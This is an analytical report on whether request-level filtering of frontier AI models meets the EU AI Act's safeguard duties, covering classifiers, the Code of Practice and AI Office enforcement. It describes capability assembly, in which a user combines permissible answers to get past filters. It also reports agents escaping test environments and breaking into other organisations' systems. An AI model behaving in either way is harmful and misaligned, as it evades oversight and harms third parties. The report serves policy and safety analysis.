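# Whether filtering each request is an adequate safeguard against misuse of frontier AI models under the EU AI Act

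## What is request-level filtering, and what would it have to prevent?

Request-level filtering means deciding whether an AI model should answer a request by looking only at that request. The companies behind the most capable models rely on it heavily to prevent misuse. As of early December 2026, the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these companies, had published no verdict on whether it is an adequate safeguard under the European Union's AI Act.

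Most of the AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk, from banned practices such as social scoring to uses with little or no risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Companies that build general-purpose models have separate duties, which are heaviest for providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, listed GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

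The EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 gives providers a way to show that they meet those duties. Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the Code sends the AI Office a Model Report on the model's risks and safeguards. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists filtering as one of several safeguards in the Code, alongside refusal training, monitoring and phased access. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would come under the systemic-risk duties. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal demands for information later that month, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

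### The path of one request

A hosted model runs on the AI company's own computers. If a user asks it about handling a toxic industrial chemical, both the question and the answer pass through the company's servers, so the company can intervene at several points. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the company can't intervene at any of those points once the file is on someone else's machine.

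An input classifier may check the question first. This is a program, often a smaller AI model, that labels text as allowed or disallowed. It gives the request a score and blocks it if the score passes a threshold that the company has chosen. A stricter threshold lowers the miss rate, the share of harmful requests that get through, but raises the false-block rate, the share of harmless requests that the filter stops. In one test in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tuned the classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges.

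If the question passes, it reaches the model, which the company has trained to refuse certain requests. This trained refusal acts as another filter. OpenAI also trains its models to give what it calls safe completions, which are replies that stay within its safety policy and may leave part of the question unanswered. For the toxic chemical, a safe completion might give advice on storage and ventilation but not explain how to make more of it. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for OpenAI's current flagship model, the company treats the model's own resistance to manipulation as one layer of protection and relies on further safeguards in production, including classifiers.

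The answer then gets its own check. In Anthropic's earlier system, an output classifier scored the answer without the question, and a harmful answer can look harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier". It scores the incoming question, then scores the answer a batch of word fragments at a time, together with the conversation that led to it.

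Running a large classifier over every exchange takes a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues split the work into two stages. The first stage uses little compute and screens all traffic. In the final design it is a linear probe, a simple statistical test on numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which uses more compute and makes the final decision. In an intermediate version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage, which presumably cleared most of it, since a first-stage flag leads to closer inspection rather than a refusal. When the team ran the final system in the background on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or roughly one in 2,000.

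The user gets an answer or a block within seconds, and "escalation" during that time usually means that a second program reviews the exchange. People get involved later, if at all. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for attempts to get around the live ones, and it lifts the filters for some users it has vetted. OpenAI has a system that pages staff who can halt a task in progress, but it describes that system for its own internal use of Astra, where the concern is what the model might do unprompted.

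Other companies describe similar parts in less detail. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compared company safety policies in 2025, listed refusal training, real-time classifiers and account-level enforcement at OpenAI, and narrow filters on biological and chemical weapons at xAI. It found no published safety framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, so it is unclear what those firms filter in practice.

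Few of these systems still judge each request in isolation. An exchange classifier already takes the conversation into account. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk (*Safety overview*, 2026). It also has a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from separate conversations. Both are forms of cross-request monitoring, also called stateful defence, which judges requests together across a conversation, an account or many accounts. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update for policymakers, describes the general strategy as defence-in-depth, in which developers stack safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that no single failure is decisive. The question for a regulator is therefore how much these safeguards still depend on judging each request, and whether that judgement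 is reliable enough.

### Requests, answers and capabilities

Misuse here means a person deliberately using a model to cause serious harm or to prepare for it. In misalignment, the model takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. Some safeguards address both, but a request filter mainly defends against misuse because it examines what a person has typed.

People who discuss filters tend to conflate three different aims: refusing a harmful request, withholding a harmful answer, and keeping a person from acquiring a harmful capability. A novelist who asks bluntly how a character might poison someone has made an alarming request, but a vague, harmless answer would be enough for the novel. A student may ask an innocent question whose full answer would include something dangerous, in which case the filter needs to stop the answer. Even when the model correctly refuses a request, the person may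 find the same facts in a library an hour later and end up with the same abilities they would have had without the filter.

Because of that last case, specialists speak of uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other resources available to them. Uplift describes a person rather than any single message, and it is the concern of public policy. The four risks that signatories of the Code must always assess all concern events in the world. CSET lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge of digital policy, warned in October, speaking to the German news agency dpa, that highly capable models might be used to develop biological weapons or fall into the hands of terrorists. OpenAI defines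 its own thresholds in the same terms. A model reaches its "High" level in biology and chemistry when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat.

Tests of safeguards, by contrast, mostly measure answers. OpenAI's main score for its safety training is the share of responses that its policies allow. Cunningham and colleagues came closer to measuring a capability. They gave testers eight questions about weapons of mass destruction and looked for any single method that drew detailed answers to most or all of them, because they reasoned that one leaked answer matters less than a reliable source of many. But the system was supposed to block all eight questions. Such a test doesn't measure how much a person could do with the answers to a set of questions that the system is supposed to allow.

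Anthropic acknowledges this limit. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, meant for models that might help with such weapons, include classifiers that Anthropic says block a narrow class of harmful information. In a passage reproduced by the website AI for Less Suffering, the company adds that the classifiers do not aim to prevent "the extraction of commonly available single pieces of information". It is hard to see how they could, since a filter that blocked every such piece would also block the teaching of chemistry.

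### When every part is permissible

Suppose a bank must report any cash deposit above a fixed amount. A customer makes several deposits over a month, each slightly below that amount. The clerk applies the rule correctly each time and reports nothing, although the total is far above the threshold. Someone who reviewed account histories would notice the pattern. They would also notice a shopkeeper who innocently deposits her takings every evening, and would need a way to tell the two customers apart.

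The counterpart for AI models is capability assembly, in which a user combines permissible answers into an ability that the provider would have refused to supply directly. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that the provider need not prohibit any of the individual answers, because the harm appears only in the combination. Even a filter that caught every prohibited request would therefore not prevent capability assembly. The natural remedy is to examine the history of requests, as a bank does with transactions, and the same paper notes that the value of such monitoring depends on how long a stretch of the interaction it covers.

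Combining answers into a usable ability is harder than adding up deposits. Someone who collects fifty correct answers about a laboratory procedure has to know which questions to ask, and still has to do the lab work. OpenAI's working hypothesis is that practical laboratory skill, especially the unwritten kind, and the ability to work out why an experiment failed are among the main obstacles to a biological attack. If so, assembling answers helps a beginner less than the number of answers would suggest. Cyberattacks are probably a worse case for the defender, because the product is itself code, so turning answers into an ability takes less work. Experiments are needed to show how well assembling answers works with real models.

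### Whom a filter could stop

How well a filter works depends largely on who is asking. Novices, who have no training in the relevant field, have the most to gain from a model but know the least about what to ask it. They are likely to ask plainly, they need the whole procedure rather than one missing step, and they cannot easily tell a sound answer from an evasive one. A filter could plausibly stop a good share of them, and providers built their filters with such users in mind. Anthropic writes that its ASL-3 deployment standard primarily addresses the use of chemical and biological weapons by people with "relatively modest resources and expertise".

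Misuse by skilled individuals is harder to filter. A security engineer or microbiologist who means harm sends requests that look like their colleagues' ordinary work, and the filter has only the text to go on. Providers respond by restricting certain kinds of task. Anthropic lets its Claude Opus 5 model search source code for security flaws at every level of access, to support people who defend their own software, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, where the source is missing. Such a rule restricts honest analysts of compiled programs as well as skilled attackers. It will slow some attackers down but seems unlikely to stop many, since a person who lacks only a few steps can often supply them by other means. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Sonnet 5 model gave limited uplift on chemical and biological weapons to people who otherwise lacked the ability, but said it was uncertain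 how far the model might speed up the work of those who already had the expertise.

An organised group, whether a criminal enterprise or a state programme, has specialists, money and time, and it can run an open-weight model if it is denied access to a hosted one. Request filters alone are unlikely to stop such a group, and Anthropic never claimed that they would. Its ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders and most threats from nation states. That exclusion was easier to defend when models could give such groups little help. In its assessment of Mythos 5, also from June 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model without its safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced actors, though it judged that the model fell short of the threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

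OpenAI faced a similar problem in September, when it found that Astra could discover and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring. It also introduced vetted access, which limits sensitive capabilities to users whose identity and purpose have been checked. A group of testers got access to the most advanced cybersecurity work first, and a programme for defenders was to come later. Vetted access depends on knowing who the user is, which is seldom clear from a single request.

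## What does EU law count as an adequate safeguard?

EU law has no general definition of an adequate safeguard for a general-purpose AI model. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to reduce large-scale risks, and a voluntary code describes how a provider should decide whether it has reduced them enough. Under that code, a filter is good enough if the risk that remains is acceptable. A low miss rate is evidence of that, but a filter with a low miss rate can still leave too much risk.

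The most relevant duty in Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The impact must result from the model's wide reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 55 contains nothing about filters, refusals or single requests, so a provider may choose its own safeguards but remains responsible for the result.

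The detail is in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The chapter sets out ten commitments, most of which are divided into more specific measures. The official text is on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### From a risk scenario to a release decision

The commitments form a procedure that starts with the provider writing risk scenarios, which describe how a systemic risk might come about. For a model with a strong knowledge of chemistry, one scenario might involve a few people with some university chemistry, a small budget and several months. Measure 2.2 leaves the number of scenarios and their level of detail to the provider, as long as both are appropriate.

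The provider then evaluates the model. Samwald and colleagues list methods including question sets, red-teaming (in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses) and human uplift studies. Some testing must be open-ended, to find unexpected behaviour. The provider uses the results to model how the scenario could lead to harm, then estimates the harm's probability and severity. This estimate can be a probability distribution, but Measure 3.4 also allows a simple matrix with ratings such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact.

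Next the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria from its own Safety and Security Framework, the document that describes how it manages risk. For the four risks that every signatory must assess, the criteria must include measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The provider sets these tiers and must justify them. Two careful companies with similar models could therefore set them differently, and one might need a much stronger filter than the other.

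If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must, under Measure 4.2, hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. It may release the model only once it has found the risk acceptable. A safeguard therefore matters in this procedure to the extent that it lowers the estimated risk.

Measure 4.1 adds a safety margin, which has to allow for later gains in the model's capabilities, tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people circumvent, deactivate or subvert. It doesn't specify how large the margin must be. Suppose the provider calculates that the risk in its chemistry scenario is acceptable only if the filter stops at least 95% of attempts, and its tests show 96%. The filter meets the threshold, but one newly discovered weakness could eliminate the margin. The provider would find it hard to argue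 that such a margin is appropriate for a risk of mass casualties.

### What Measure 5.1 requires

Measure 5.1, the main provision on safeguards, requires them to be appropriate, including "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Its examples of such pressure are fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking. Fine-tuning is further training, which an attacker can use to remove a model's refusals. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. The provider must also take account of how it releases the model, so it can't rely on server-side filters for an open-weight model.

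The Code of Practice lists eight examples of safeguards. One is monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs. The others are training the model to refuse, staging access (for instance by limiting use to vetted customers), cleaning the training data, giving other organisations tools to reduce risk, quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour, measures for groups of AI agents, and a catch-all for emerging methods. None of the eight is compulsory or automatically enough. The entry on monitoring and filtering isn't limited to one request at a time, so it can cover monitoring across requests as well as a classifier that checks each message.

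The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues also distinguish best practice, the methods that providers accept as the best available, from the state of the art, which goes beyond it. In the recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain the text's purpose), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A provider therefore can't defend a filter just by showing that its competitors use the same kind.

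The word "including" is defined to mean that the items after it are a minimum and indicate what else belongs. An appropriate safeguard must therefore at least be robust under attack. A filter could withstand every known jailbreak and still be inappropriate because it leaves open another route to the same harm.

### Testing the safeguard and reporting its limits

Appendix 3 requires a provider to test a safeguard more thoroughly the more its acceptance decision relies on that safeguard. A provider that considers its model safe to release mainly because of its filters must therefore test them more broadly and deeply than one that relies mostly on vetted access. In its tests, the provider must take into account whether the safeguard works as planned, whether people have got around it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change.

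Testers must also be at least as good at drawing out the model's capabilities as the people in the relevant misuse scenario, and they must work with the tools that real users are likely to have. Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. The results need external validity, so they must be a fair guide to what happens outside the test. In the chemistry scenario, the group has several months. A test made up only of isolated questions, all of which the filter should block, would be a poor match for what such a group could do. This conclusion follows from applying the drafters' general standards to that scenario, although they don't state it and Appendix 3 doesn't mention the combined effect of separate requests.

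Independent evaluators must also test the model unless the provider searched early and still failed to appoint anyone qualified, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that already counts as a safe reference. Among other conditions for the second exception, the provider must foresee no materially different risk scenario, and the new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences.

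Measure 3.5 requires signatories to keep gathering information about the model after release. It lists eleven example methods, including searching public forums and known malware for patterns of use, collecting information on breaches of the usage rules, and analysing logs of inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy. Signatories must take these methods into account but need not adopt them all. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office explained how analysing real use can support this monitoring and contribute to risk assessments, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

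Measure 3.5 also gives outsiders a way to check the provider's claims. Unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators could compare the two to estimate how much the safeguards reduce what a determined user can do with the model. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

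In its Model Report, the provider must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe its safety margins, and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). Measure 7.3 requires it to describe every safety mitigation, how each one meets Measure 5.1, and the mitigations' limitations. It must also compare the risks when the safeguards are in place with the risks when the model's capabilities are fully elicited.

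Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers do not aim to block single facts that are commonly available, and this kind of limitation belongs in a Model Report. The provider's justification might fail if there were good evidence that people can assemble a dangerous capability from such facts. If that evidence appeared and materially undermined the justification, the provider would have to update its report within a reasonable time. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months regardless.

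### Does the Code cover capability assembly?

The drafters did not mention capability assembly, and a provider's lawyer could argue that it falls outside Measure 5.1. Jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks defeat a safeguard, but when a person combines permissible answers, the filter has worked as designed. Measure 4.1's wording about circumventing, deactivating or subverting safeguards is also a poor fit. The drafters mentioned "multi-turn interactions" when they defined harmful manipulation, but not when they defined chemical or cyber risks.

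The provider's lawyer could also argue that a duty to be suspicious of harmless questions is disproportionate. The recitals encourage targeted methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing a model's usefulness in medicine, and such a duty might unduly reduce it. The Act's definition of systemic risk may help the provider more, because it covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. If a library or an older model supplies the same pieces of information, the provider can argue that its model adds no such risk.

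The opposing argument starts from the chapter's interpretation clause, in which signatories accept that every measure should be read in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and that this purposive approach is particularly important because AI develops so quickly. Measure 5.1 also introduces its two attacks with "e.g.", so the list is open. Finally, the definition of chemical and biological risk covers significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors. Because that definition concerns what people become able to do, it still applies when someone overcomes the barriers by using fifty answers that are each permissible.

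The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses established legal methods to interpret a different commitment. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, the purpose of the provision, proportionality, and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect. When these methods are applied to Measure 5.1, the strongest support for the narrow reading is the ordinary meaning of the measure's examples. The definitions and the stated purpose favour the wide reading. So does *effet utile*, because a provider that could ignore capability assembly might follow every measure and still leave a serious risk almost unchanged.

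*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) defines adequacy more explicitly in a related area. It added a ban on AI systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material without adequate safeguards. According to one of its recitals, these safeguards may include filters, and they are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers must allow for foreseeable misuse, including circumvention that needs no significant technical modification.

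This approach resembles the Code's because it judges a safeguard by its result under foreseeable use. But it can't settle what Measure 5.1 means, because it belongs to a different rule. It also deals with a different kind of harm. The prohibited image is itself the harm, so a check on each output could in principle catch it, but such a check couldn't catch capability assembly.

The narrow reading may be right that "adversarial pressure" covers only attempts to defeat a safeguard, but the provider still has to write appropriate risk scenarios, estimate their probability and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. If capability assembly is a foreseeable route to serious harm, an estimate that leaves it out is too low, and the provider would fail at that earlier step under either reading of Measure 5.1.

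The wide reading requires a provider to take capability assembly into account, but it doesn't prescribe a remedy. A provider might show through experiments that assembled answers give novices little uplift, or it might restrict the sensitive capabilities to vetted users. In either case, its safeguards could be adequate without cross-request monitoring. Much of the legal disagreement therefore depends on empirical facts about how much capability people can assemble and how much of it they could get elsewhere.

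The AI Office could remove some of the doubt, because signatories accept that the chapter should be interpreted in accordance with the Office's guidance. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs asked for continuing guidance on how to comply in light of new developments.

### A short adequacy test

These provisions yield a test that a regulator could apply to one model and one risk at a time. The safeguards are adequate if the answer to each question is yes:

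1. Do the risk scenarios cover the foreseeable routes to harm, including those in which every request is permissible? (Measure 2.2)
2. Have testers with skills and tools like those of the people in the scenarios, and enough time, tried to get past the safeguards or achieve the same harm without triggering them? (Appendix 3)
3. Is the remaining risk acceptable under criteria that the provider has justified, with a margin for safeguards that fail? (Measure 4.1)
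4. Are the safeguards at least state of the art, or can the provider conclusively rule out the risk with something simpler? (Recital (a) and Measure 5.1)
5. Has the provider stated the safeguards' limitations and the conditions that would defeat its justification, and is it looking for those conditions after release? (Measures 3.5, 7.2 and 7.3)

The AI Office has not adopted this interpretation. A provider that favours the narrow reading would object to the second half of the first question. The fourth question is stricter than its source, the recital, which says only that appropriate measures will "often" require the state of the art.

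Request-level filtering could pass this test for a model that adds little to what people can already do, because the remaining risk would be low. If a model could substantially help an attacker, its provider cannot answer yes to the second question by testing only whether the filter blocks prohibited requests, even if the filter blocks almost all of them. The risk might still be acceptable, but the provider would not have shown that it is.

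### What signing the Code proves

The European Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. The Commission tells providers that signing and following it will reduce their administrative burden and give them more legal certainty than other methods. Their confirmation applies to the Code and doesn't certify any particular company's filters.

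The Code's first objective states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Signing the Code is weaker evidence than adhering to it, because a signature is only a promise to follow it. A harmonised standard, a European technical standard that the Commission has requested to support a law, has a stronger legal effect because a provider that complies with one gets a presumption of conformity for the duties it covers. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice until such a standard appears. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page applies the same arrangement to the general duties of all model providers.

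In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the full Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The others were Cohere, Aleph Alpha, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Bria AI, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter matters only to the few providers of the most advanced models, so signing it probably makes little practical difference to many of the listed companies. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not listed, though the Commission notes that new signatories may not appear immediately.

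Companies that do not sign the Code have the same duties under Article 55, including assessing and mitigating systemic risks. They must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission, which assesses those means and can fine companies that fall short. They can organise their risk assessment differently and need not follow the Code's format for a Model Report, but the Code is still an obvious point of comparison. CSET called its Safety and Security chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. A non-signatory that relied on request-level filtering alone would probably face much the same questions about capability assembly as a signatory, but without an agreed procedure for answering them.

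## What has the AI Office done and concluded so far?

By early December 2026 the AI Office had questioned providers about their safety measures and was reviewing the replies. It had not published a conclusion about any company's safeguards. Most of what outsiders know about its questions comes from interviews, press briefings and lawyers who advise or represent providers.

### The powers in force since August

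The providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before they became enforceable. During that year the AI Office discussed risk assessments and safeguards with providers in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as the Office's "first tool of choice" and says they will continue. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, has also had four formal powers for cases that the dialogues do not resolve.

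Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that providers must keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission could use this power to ask for a provider's own measurements of how often its filters fail.

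Article 92 allows the Commission to test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets out how. The Commission may ask for the model's parameters, its source code, the computers that host it and every level of access the provider's employees have. The provider must remove constraints that would materially impede the evaluation and, if necessary, switch off any logging that would show it what the evaluators are doing. Evaluators could therefore run the same tasks with and without a model's filters, and the provider would find it hard to adjust those filters to suit the test. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

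Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In principle, it could use this power to order a provider to add cross-request monitoring. It can also make a provider's commitments binding.

Article 101 sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The higher maximum given in some press reports, such as the €35 million or 7% of turnover reported by The Indian Express, applies to banned practices, not to breaches of Article 55.

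Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing. If a breach appears likely at first sight and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings.

Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that models on the market before August 2025 have a transition period, so these powers do not apply to every model in the same way. The companies' newest models came out too late to qualify.

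### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reported that Commissioner Virkkunen had confirmed the first use of the new powers that week. A law-firm note on the legal news site Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which can't be right because the press had already reported the requests by then. The mistake may come from a LinkedIn post about enforcement that Virkkunen published that weekend, quoted in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

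The requests covered safety and copyright. On safety, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, including how they protect the buildings and computers that hold it. It also asked how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Only some developers of the most advanced models received these questions. The Commission had already been in close contact with the others for months, so the lack of a letter doesn't indicate approval.

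The copyright requests went to more than 30 companies. According to Virkkunen, these were developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Several reports merged this group with the companies that were asked about safety. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cited a spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. Arab 48 later described replies from more than 30 companies about their safety measures.

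Euractiv's version is more convincing because it draws on an interview with the Commissioner, and the Mondaq note makes the same distinction. Mätzler also reports that only providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Code's drafters expected no more than about 15 companies in that category, so it would be surprising if 30 had received the safety questions. The Commission has not said how many providers received them.

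Companies had to reply to the letters, though there is some confusion about this. Article 91, which governs requests to model providers, states that the provider "shall supply the information requested". Mätzler says the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The Mondaq note explains that, under separate rules for certain AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple" request and must answer only one that the Commission issues by formal decision. Article 91 makes no such distinction. Euractiv reports that if a company does not respond, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to answer, but this possible escalation doesn't make the first letter optional.

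Of the questions reported so far, the one about monitoring after release is the most relevant to request-level filtering. One company might describe how it reviews accounts and looks for patterns across conversations, while another might have little more than a classifier that scores each exchange. The Office could learn from the answers which companies judge requests together. The question about outside evaluators is also relevant, since testers who can use only the public product can count the harmful answers that get through but can't measure how much capability the filters withhold. None of the published accounts mentions a question about miss rates or capability assembly.

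### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Office later sent a second round of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic alone, about incidents in which their AI agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one.)

Sources disagree about when it did so. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that the Commission contacted both companies in October. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* quotes Virkkunen, who told journalists in Lisbon that the questions had gone out the previous Friday, 6 November. She distinguished them from the earlier, general request, which the companies had already answered.

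November is the better-supported date for the detailed questions. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports two requests to each company, which fits one in August and one in November, and says the Commission received their replies on 24 November. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported a request about the incidents in mid-October, but the topics it listed match the August questions. Bloomberg's sources may have meant an additional, less formal approach.

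The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

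In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, although the decision might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. A request for information comes before any formal investigation and does not imply that the company broke the law, although a Punto Informatico headline had already announced an investigation in October.

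Any proceedings would probably begin with a dispute over whether the Act applies. The Act contains exemptions for research and development before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources argued that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could contest both arguments. These exemptions would help a provider much less in a case of customer misuse, because customers normally use a model already on the market.

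### Escaped agents and misuse by customers

The OpenAI incident involved several hundred agents running in a closed environment for cybersecurity tests. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in the company's internal software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic's three incidents happened because its testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the test environment, giving the Claude model real internet access in what should have been a simulation. The model got into the systems of three organisations, partly by exploiting weak passwords.

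Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public, officials confirmed in a Reuters report relayed by Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Virkkunen also mentioned incidents involving Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models when she addressed the Office's scientific advisers on 9 October.

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents involved no malicious customer for a request filter to stop. Testers who want to know whether a model can hack must ask it to hack, a request that a filter should refuse from an unvetted member of the public. The failures were in containing the agents and in noticing what they did. A company with excellent filters could have had the same accident, so the number of such incidents cannot be used to estimate a filter's miss rate.

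The incidents are still relevant to filters because they give some idea of what a customer might do with the same model after getting past its safeguards. If a model can break into a well-known company's systems without help, each harmful request the filter misses could do more damage, and a miss rate that was acceptable for a weaker model may be too high. Filters also face some of the same monitoring problems. An agent may open a web page, save a file and log in to a service without any single step looking alarming, so someone has to examine the whole sequence. If newer models are harder to monitor, as the Commission's question suggests, any safeguard that depends on reading what a model writes could become less reliable.

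To learn how well filters prevent misuse, the Office would need different records. For a known case, it would want the person's requests, the filter's decision on each, the account's history and a description of what the person achieved. It could then tell whether the filter had missed a prohibited request or had correctly allowed a series of permissible ones that together did harm. It could also find cases where the filter worked but the person got the same help elsewhere. As reported, the November questions include no request for such records.

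Virkkunen's October warning about terrorists and biological weapons concerned the future. She said the risks at that point were mainly in cybersecurity, according to cash.ch, a Swiss financial news site. The recent incidents may have drawn the Office's attention towards loss of control, which is understandable, since those are the cases it has to deal with.

### What the Office can check for itself

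The Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave these figures in a parliamentary reply, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If 5 to 15 companies have systemic-risk duties, the safety unit has roughly three to eight people for each. The Office had gained another 38 staff by the start of August, according to Associated Press reporting cited by Financial Express, but it is unclear how many work on safety.

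Pour Demain, a non-profit that works on AI policy, considered the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate. It recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That number can't be compared directly with the size of the safety unit, since supervision also includes copyright and documentation. But even with the new recruits, the Office would probably struggle to test every major model repeatedly.

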